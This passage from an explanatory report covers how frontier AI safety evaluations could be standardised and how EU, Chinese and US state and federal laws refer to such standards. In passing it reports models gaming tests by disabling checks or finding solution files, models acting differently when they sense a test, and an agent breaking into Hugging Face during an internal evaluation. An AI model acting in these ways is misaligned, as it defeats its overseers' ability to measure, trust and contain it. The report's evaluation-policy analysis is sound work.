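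Ten runs can still settle some questions. If a model's true success rate were only 1%, three or more successes in ten would turn up about once in 9,000 such tests. AISI's first result is therefore strong evidence that the model could do the task at all. Showing that a model's success rate is low takes more runs. A laboratory needs about 300 runs with no successes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A committee that sets a threshold is therefore also deciding how much testing is needed. The lower the threshold, the more runs it takes to show that a model falls below it, though a few runs may be enough to show that a model exceeds it.

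### The same model under different protocols

Sampling error can be calculated, but the choice of protocol can change a score by much more, and the usual error bars do not include that effect.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, the software that gives a model information, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model keep track of long tasks.

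Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different properties. The standard harness suits comparisons between models, which is how the foundation uses its result. A safety evaluator usually wants to know the most that a model can do, because a capable attacker will also look for the best harness. The International Network draws much the same distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guidance document. Evaluators should always score outputs by the same rules, but they may vary prompts and settings between models to bring out what each can do. The drawback for a standard is that the measured maximum then depends on the evaluator's skill, budget and effort, so a weak attempt can make a model look safer than it is.

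The scoring method can affect a result even more. METR, an American research organisation that tests advanced AI, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The three estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

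Cheating here means getting a high score without solving the task. The International Network lists examples such as looking up the answers online, disabling a check that the model's program fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Counting these attempts as failures makes sense if the buyer wants to know whether the model programs reliably. It makes less sense if the worry is that a model will get round the limits its operators set, because finding an unguarded solution file is then part of the ability being tested. A standard method needs a rule for scoring these attempts, and the committee can choose one only after deciding what the test is for.

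The protocol also has to cover less obvious settings. According to the International Network's guidance, a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. Different cloud providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because some compress it or reduce how much text it can take in. The evaluator must record whether the developer's safeguards were on, how much reasoning effort the model could use, and any attempt to get round refusals.

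### What the International Network has agreed

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members met in San Diego in late 2025. In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

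Several of the eight concern planning and method. Evaluators should say what an evaluation is for before they run it, decide whether they are testing a model at its best or in ordinary use, estimate their uncertainty, and check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts. Others concern reporting. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them, and present the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. The members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

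An auditor could check most of these points, so they would work well in a standard on how to conduct and report evaluations. They are not a test method, because two laboratories could follow all eight and still choose different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules.

The members left five questions open. Besides the use of risk models, UK AISI lists what evaluators with limited money and staff should put first, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. The remaining question is how much to publish. A laboratory cannot repeat a test without its details, but the details of a biological weapons test could help someone who wants to build one. Canada's contribution to the network's series on good practice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes that evaluators publish enough for others to understand, trust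 and responsibly use the results. That is a sensible aim, although it leaves the hard cases to judgement. (ISED is Canada's industry ministry.)

The guidance that followed in July 2026 is much more specific. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, and is written for third-party evaluators. One of its main recommendations addresses what the network describes as a common and consequential mistake, in which an evaluator tries dozens of prompts on a set of questions, picks the one that worked best, and reports its score on the same questions. Part of that score is luck, so the guidance recommends three separate sets of items: two to five items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

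This precaution makes the final score less precise because fewer questions count toward it. With a benchmark of 100 questions, only about 25 would be left for the final score, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The network calls the percentages for dividing the items a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. A standard would need a firmer rule, perhaps a minimum number of items for the final set.

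The guidance also recommends running each test item several times and having people check automatic graders, since another language model often does the scoring. UK AISI, writing about the network's meeting in Seoul, expects agreement among leading institutes to make evaluations easier to compare.

However, the guidance covers only automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, studies of uplift, and the interpretation of results. The network thus has detailed common practice for the tests that are easiest to standardise, but much less for those that matter most for dangerous capabilities. AI 800-2 has a similar limit. Kristen Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable tasks that stay the same over time,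 and less well where people take part or conditions change. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers NIST its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents, which a single accuracy score measures poorly.

The members have also tested agents together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led and other members joined. It covered the leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to develop better shared ways of testing agents.

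Measurement institutes in other fields send the same sample, such as contaminated water, to several laboratories and compare the readings to learn which differences come from the method and which from the laboratory. AI models are harder to compare this way because two institutes may receive slightly different versions of a model from different providers, connect it to different tools, or test it in different languages. Their results may then disagree even if both measured correctly. A joint exercise can separate these causes only if the institutes change one at a time, which takes more runs than testing the model once.

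The written guidance draws on some of what the members learned from working together, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It still did not cover agents a year after Australia first published its account of the joint exercise. At the Seoul meeting, members were still discussing the difficulties they had met in evaluating agents. Joint testing also lets smaller members help develop methods that they could not develop alone.

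### Measuring uplift

Even a well-run test of a model on its own doesn't measure how much the model helps the person using it. A model may know a great deal of biology and still be little help to someone who has never held a pipette. An uplift study measures this help directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with the tools they would otherwise have, such as an internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. If the study is large enough, random assignment lets them attribute a difference in results to the model rather than to the people.

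Developers and governments worry about biological misuse mainly because a model might enable people to do work they otherwise could not. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is the agency's attempt to establish common practice for evaluating such uplift.

The best-known test of that worry is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices for laboratory work in biology and gave some of them access to mid-2025 language models, while the others had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with the models completed the main set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

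The result is only partly reassuring about those models. So few people finished that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet to about 7 points in favour of the models. The trial therefore could not rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. A standard based only on whether a trial found a statistically significant effect would encourage small trials, because they seldom find one. The standard should instead be based on how large an uplift the trial could exclude.

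*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed transcripts from the 2025 trial run by the research organisation Active Site. One explanation for the trial's result was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. The reanalysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

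Because bad advice was part of the problem, newer models could help novices more in the next trial. Better models might have made little difference if tacit knowledge had been the only obstacle. Good advice on paper still does not establish that novices would succeed in the lab. A standard for uplift studies should require researchers to keep the transcripts, because the completion rates alone could not have shown why the models failed to help.

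Uplift trials have further difficulties that drug trials mostly avoid. Paskov, Wei and colleagues argue in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that the methods are well established but researchers have paid too little attention to how they interact with the peculiarities of frontier AI. A developer may update a model halfway through a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. People get better at using AI, so novices in 2027 may get more out of the same model than novices in 2025 did. The comparison group is changing too, because the ordinary search engines it uses now have AI built in.

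METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests one way to handle the changing baseline. METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a model-training program, and eight hours to work on it. It randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

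The pilot compared working with the newer model to working with the older one, but compared neither to working without AI. That could be an advantage for a standard, because an older model could serve as a fixed reference, much as chemists calibrate instruments against a material of known composition. But somebody would have to keep the old model available and unchanged for years, and companies that regularly retire their models have little reason to do so. METR's task was harmless and took a day, whereas a trial of laboratory skills takes much longer, and its designers have to find safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be informative.

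### Whether the science is ready

Some researchers and officials think it is too early to standardise safety evaluations, and considerable evidence supports their view. The choice of scoring rule can change an estimate twentyfold, institutes have no common practice for testing agents, and the main biology trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. A premature standard would also be hard to correct once companies had trained their models to pass the test.

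The opposing view is that standardising measurement improves it. While every laboratory uses its own method, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the models or because of the tests. A common method, even a mediocre one, makes the disagreements visible and gives researchers something to improve. A precedent from medicine is CONSORT, a list of what a report on a randomised trial should contain. The researchers who wrote it could ask everyone to report how many patients had dropped out without first agreeing on which drugs worked or how large an effect was worthwhile.

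The two sides disagree less when each part of a standard is considered separately. Rules for reporting the statistical model, the number of runs, the harness, the treatment of cheating, and the full logs are ready now. A poorly chosen reporting rule would do little harm, and most of the problems described above came to light only because evaluators had reported such details. Fixed protocols for particular tests are ready in a few areas, mainly automated question-and-answer tests. Thresholds are the least ready because they require all the other parts and a risk model.

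Evaluation awareness is a harder problem for both sides. A model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of this, but warns that a model may be aware without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this. Repeating the test does not help, because the error is in the same direction every time. Agreement between laboratories does not help either, since ten institutes could run an identical protocol on a model that recognises the test, get the same reassuring result and all be wrong. A standard test might be easier to recognise, because its format would be public and descriptions of it would end up in the training data for new models.

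This strengthens the case against relying on one fixed test, especially for how a model tends to behave, but it is a weaker argument against evaluation standards in general. A standard could require laboratories to vary the test setting, search transcripts for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use. Without common rules, a developer that looked hard for such signs would appear to have a worse model than one that had not looked.

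Tests also age quickly. A test stops being useful when the best models all score near the top, or when its questions leak into training data. Hong and colleagues published their trial about half a year after the models it tested were current, and within another nine months the reanalysis had found that newer models gave better advice. If a committee wrote specific test questions into a standard on the timetable of EN 18286, the test would be obsolete by the time it was published.

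It could instead standardise how laboratories build, check and replace the questions. TC260's test bank for chatbots is a step towards this. NIST also withholds the test data for its testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secrecy helps the questions stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. The remaining technical difficulty is making this year's questions as hard as last year's. Examination boards solve this by estimating the difficulty of each question, and the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3 produce such estimates for AI benchmarks.

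NIST's Metrology Center is an online collection of measurement methods and tools for AI. NIST states that including a method does not mean it has endorsed or validated the method, or found it suitable for any purpose. The collection helps evaluators find methods, but a regulator could not hold a developer to anything in it.

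## How law makes companies follow a standard

Laws in the European Union, China and several American states already refer to standards, although evaluators have not yet agreed on how to test frontier models. EU law presumes that a company has met its legal duties if it follows certain standards. California and New York require developers to publish how they deal with standards. China can order companies to comply with a standard. Bills before the US Congress would go further by letting the government stop a model's release, in some cases because the model falls short of a federal standard.

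### The European presumption

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "shall be presumed" to meet the act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The article does not require anyone to follow a standard.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to run a quality management system with 13 elements, from a strategy for complying with the law to procedures for reporting serious incidents. If the firm follows EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the act, it can show an inspector its records under that standard. An authority that still objects has to show that the firm departed from the standard or that the standard doesn't cover the point in dispute. A competitor may build its own system instead, but must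 then prove that the system does everything Article 17 requires. That is slower and riskier, so most firms will probably use the standard.

The presumption from EN 18286 does not cover the act's separate requirements on training data, accuracy or human oversight, for which European committees are writing other standards. For some products, applying standards also makes assessment easier. Under Article 43, a provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

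EN 18286 helps companies prove that they meet legal requirements that do not yet apply. The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, which is over 13 months after the Commission announced the citation. It postponed those for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, to 2 August 2028. Companies can use the time to set up their systems, and the standards committee can use it to finish the other documents.

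Article 41 lets the Commission write its own common specifications if no suitable standard is available. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not match the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time.

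Common specifications carry the same presumption as harmonised standards, but they are more binding, because a company that departs from one must justify its own solution as at least equivalent to the Commission's. They are meant to be temporary, and the Commission has to repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

### The Code of Practice for frontier models

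Article 40 of the EU AI Act mentions general-purpose models, so a harmonised standard for frontier models could also give companies a presumption of conformity. No such standard exists, because the Commission's request for standards covered only high-risk systems. The Commission also cannot fall back on writing common specifications for frontier models, because Article 41 lets it do so only after it has requested a standard for them.

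The act nevertheless gives the largest developers duties written as if agreed methods already existed. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although laboratories have no such protocols for most dangerous capabilities.

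The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap for the time being. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The code's chapter on safety and security has ten commitments, which together describe a procedure. A developer writes a framework that explains how it will manage severe risks. For each model it then looks for possible risks, and it must always consider four of them:

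- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company tests the model, estimates the risks and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. When it brings the model to the EU market, it gives the AI Office a report on the tests and its reasons for going ahead. It must generally also let independent evaluators examine the model, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe.

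The code is more exact about reporting incidents than about acceptable risk. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The European system makes thresholds for acceptable risk a legal matter but does not set any. Each developer defines its own tiers of capability, decides where the unacceptable ones begin, and has to justify this to the AI Office.

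Signing the code also protects a developer less than following a harmonised standard would, because only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 55 still applies to both.

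Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

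These powers apply regardless of where the developer has its offices, so an American company that sells a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one. The powers don't ensure that the Commission can tell a good safety evaluation from a poor one, and a fine for inadequate testing will be hard to defend in court as long as experts disagree about what adequate testing is.

### Disclosure in California and New York

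California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025 and refers to standards more loosely. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

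That clause requires an explanation, but it doesn't name any standards, ask for a list of them, or require the developer to adopt any. A company could probably satisfy its wording by writing that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's drafts, found no settled method for testing biological risks, and used its own. If a company left the subject out altogether, its published framework would be incomplete, which is a violation.

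Once a large developer puts a voluntary standard into its framework, SB 53 makes that standard enforceable. The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. A developer can still amend its framework to drop the standard, but it must publish the new version and the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

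This arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague, because committing to a demanding standard gives the attorney general something precise to enforce, while a vague description gives very little. Publicity encourages them to be specific, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks. The strength of that pressure depends on whether anybody reads the frameworks closely and how much detail the state requires. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

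One clause of SB 53 works more like the European presumption. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer can then meet the Californian duty by following it. Guidance that is not binding under federal law could therefore acquire legal effect in California.

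New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53 and has a similar clause on national and international standards, though it requires developers to describe in detail how they handle those standards. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a developer doesn't break the law merely by using no outside standard, as long as its framework addresses how it handles such standards.

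The fines are small for companies of this size. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin, and a far smaller share of what the leading developers earn. Reputation and the threat of stricter laws probably do more than the fines to make developers take their frameworks seriously.

Critics mainly object to companies writing their own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of other signatories asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards for advanced AI instead of leaving this to the companies. They argued that transparency is not enough without such standards, because neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether developers follow best practice or even their own commitments. SB 53 partly addresses the concern about commitments by making them enforceable, but it does nothing about weak commitments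 that companies keep.

California may soon go beyond disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom's government has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, have independent evaluators continuously oversee the major developers, and cap the computing power that companies use to have AI do AI research. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. None of it was law yet, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin thinks California can act before Congress does, partly because the state's governor and legislature broadly agree. He expects the main threat to the plan to come from the courts.

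### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

The most direct way for law to make companies follow a standard is to make the standard itself mandatory, as China's Standardization Law allows. Companies must implement mandatory national standards and may not sell products or provide services that fall short of them. The state may issue such standards to protect life and health, property, national security and the environment, and to meet the basic needs of economic and social management. Under this law, the state only encourages the use of recommended standards.

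One of China's mandatory standards, GB 45438-2025, already applies to generative AI. It has been in force since September 2025 and specifies how services must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, using both visible marks and data embedded in the file, but it doesn't limit what a model can do.

The safety standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, but it has practical force because companies must usually register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials have applied this requirement to the main public chatbots. The company applies to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which examines the documents before the national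 office decides. A company could in theory assess its model by another method, but it would then have to persuade officials who are used to seeing the standard one, while its competitors' products were already on sale.

TC260's technical document of February 2024 required providers to assess themselves against it and submit the results when they filed. The national standard continues this approach. Under the technical document, the question bank for the test with the 90% pass mark holds at least 2,000 questions, and each assessment uses at least 1,000 of them. The refusal test, which has a 95% pass mark, uses at least 300 questions. A third test uses at least 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. The document also requires people to inspect at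 least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable.

Numbers like these are possible because the test is easy to repeat. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on a pass rate of 90% is only about two percentage points either way, whereas ten runs of a simulated cyberattack leave a range about 50 points wide. Testers can count the acceptable answers, though they may still disagree about which ones qualify.

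The tests are nearly all about content. The technical document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for services such as medical advice. The first group includes incitement to subversion, terrorism and violence. The scoring does not measure whether a model could break into a computer network or help a novice culture a virus. A model with such dangerous capabilities could therefore pass every test if its answers avoided the listed risks.

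The registration rules are also limited to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer could run a powerful model inside its own laboratory for months before the rules applied.

Still, the mechanism would also suit a standard for testing dangerous capabilities. If one of the 16 national standards that TC260's new AI safety group is considering set out such a test, the regulator could start asking for the results at registration without any new law. The standard could remain "recommended", and companies would follow it because they need an official to accept their applications.

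Chinese law can also turn a company's choice of standard into an obligation. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards their products and services follow, and makes them civilly liable if a product does not meet the technical requirements they declared. SB 53 treats safety frameworks similarly, though the Chinese rule applies to every industry and long predates generative AI.

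### Approval before release: four American bills

American federal law has no equivalent of any of these links for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The September accord between Trump and the leading companies is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

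Several members of Congress want the government to be able to block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of their proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations. A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA) do the testing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November.

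| Bill | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards; the new regulator runs the evaluation system | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, if the model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
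| MONITOR Act | The new regulator runs the evaluation system | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding the approval that every release needs |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the Defense Department and the NSA | The NSA | Release depends on following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |

The FRONTIER Act leaves the companies the most freedom. The version introduced in July covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent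 organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that an under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers and that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Without binding federal standards, the reviewers would have to judge a developer largely by its own plan. That may be sensible while the science is still developing, since a reviewer can notice a flaw that no written test would catch. But two licensed reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more lenient one. The government would probably still need something like a standard, if only to decide which reviewers to license.

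The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making a safety standard binding in the ordinary sense. The government would write the standards, and its own evaluators would test each model before the company deployed it internally and before it was released to the public. The commerce secretary could stop a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three they compare.

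They add that it is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, the federal testing centre, which they call by its earlier name, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. An inspector could check some of these limits much more easily than others. Computing power can be counted, but two laboratories would not yet measure capability growth the same way, since METR's estimates for a single model varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule. A court asked to enforce a limit on growth would first have to decide whose measurement to accept.

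The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, those measures would apply from the autumn of 2028. The testing centre could use that time to recruit the evaluators and write the standards that the bill would depend on.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. In a licensing system like this, the developer has to make the case for release, and the model normally stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. By contrast, to use an emergency power, officials have to notice a danger and quickly build a case for intervening.

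The American AI Security Act reverses that default. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government failed to complete the review in time, the developer could go ahead. Companies would know when they could release their products, but an understaffed agency would in effect approve any model it did not finish reviewing in time. Sixty days is enough for several hundred automated runs, but it is very short for a randomised trial that has to recruit hundreds of novices and teach them to work safely in a laboratory.

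Gottheimer prefers government reviews because, he says, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. The point about clearances is persuasive for tests that involve classified knowledge about weapons. Clearances matter less for tests of other subjects, such as whether a model misleads its users or evades its operators' controls. Private researchers have done much of the published work on those subjects.

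Anthropic, an AI developer, has proposed a much narrower power. It circulated a draft bill under which the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Involving a judge protects companies from arbitrary or politically motivated orders, but the government would need evidence strong enough for court, perhaps within days, about a danger that evaluators find hard to measure. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused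 harm on the scale in the bill, but this is limited reassurance because the bill's test is whether harm is foreseeable.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a power applies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach that prompted the bill would apparently not have been covered, because the bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

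A rule that applies only at public release has the same gap. The SAFE AI Act narrows it by requiring tests before internal use, but an accident can happen during a test, as one did at OpenAI. A standard for frontier models would therefore need to cover how developers contain a model while they test it, and a law would need to make that requirement apply during testing.

The bills also have to settle what happens to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the act would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under a revision Trahan outlined on 19 November, stricter state laws would survive. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills they compare would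 override such laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on (the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

The technology industry has long argued for a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The industry's complaint about differing state laws is reasonable, because testing the same model in several ways costs money and may not make anyone safer. A shared standard could remove much of that cost even without a single national law. If several states accepted the same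 test report, a developer would need to run the test only once, and each state could still decide what to do about a bad result.

Whether any of these bills will become law is very uncertain. In the November elections the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory frameworks for frontier developers, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The three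 bills that Hashim and colleagues compare have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

### Does law freeze immature standards?

Many engineers would object to all these links, arguing that the standards are not ready. A company whose legal position depends on a particular test will design its models and procedures around that test. If the test proves poor, the company has little reason to look for a better one, and the legislature may take years to amend the law, far longer than most tests of frontier AI stay useful.

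A law can refer to a standard without copying it. The legislature sets the duty, such as evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, and leaves the method to the standard, which experts can revise. Jacobs similarly says the SAFE AI Act is built to adapt as the technology changes.

How well a law's reference to a standard works depends on the kind of reference. A **dated reference** points to one edition, and a new edition has no legal effect until an authority adopts it. An **undated reference** points to whichever edition is current. The EU uses dated references for harmonised standards, so the Commission has to assess and cite each new edition of EN 18286. Similarly, when a US federal regulation incorporates an outside document, federal publication rules limit the incorporation to the edition the government approved. If a federal regulation cited a NIST test method in 2027 and NIST published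 a better one in 2028, developers would still have to use the old one until the regulating agency amended its rule.

SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to national and international standards without naming any document, so it covers future standards as well as current ones. The law can stay current because it does not require any particular method, but this also means it demands little of companies.

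The EU's rules for frontier models fall somewhere in between. Article 55 refers to the "state of the art", so a developer that kept using an obsolete test would be breaking the rule even if nobody had amended it. Under the act, the AI Office must also encourage revisions of the code as standards emerge, and the Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law. But what counts as the state of the art is a matter of opinion, and many of the people best placed to judge it work for the companies being regulated.

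Easy updating is risky because a body that can tighten a standard without a vote in the legislature can also loosen it. NIST's AI centre has had three names and two rather different missions in three years, and a statute that relied on whatever methods it was currently using would bring each change of direction into law. Dated references protect against this because an elected or accountable authority has to approve every change, but that approval also makes updates slower.

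The objection is strongest against fixed tests and pass marks, and weak against duties that will make sense however the science develops. A legislature can require developers to admit outside evaluators and report accidents to the government, and can decide which official may stop a release, without a settled measure of biological uplift. If a law does cite test methods, it could give each one an expiry date, so that outdated methods lapse unless someone renews them. The law would then also need a fallback in case no replacement is ready, such as the common specifications that the AI Act provides for high-risk systems.

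## How governments encourage uptake without a legal duty

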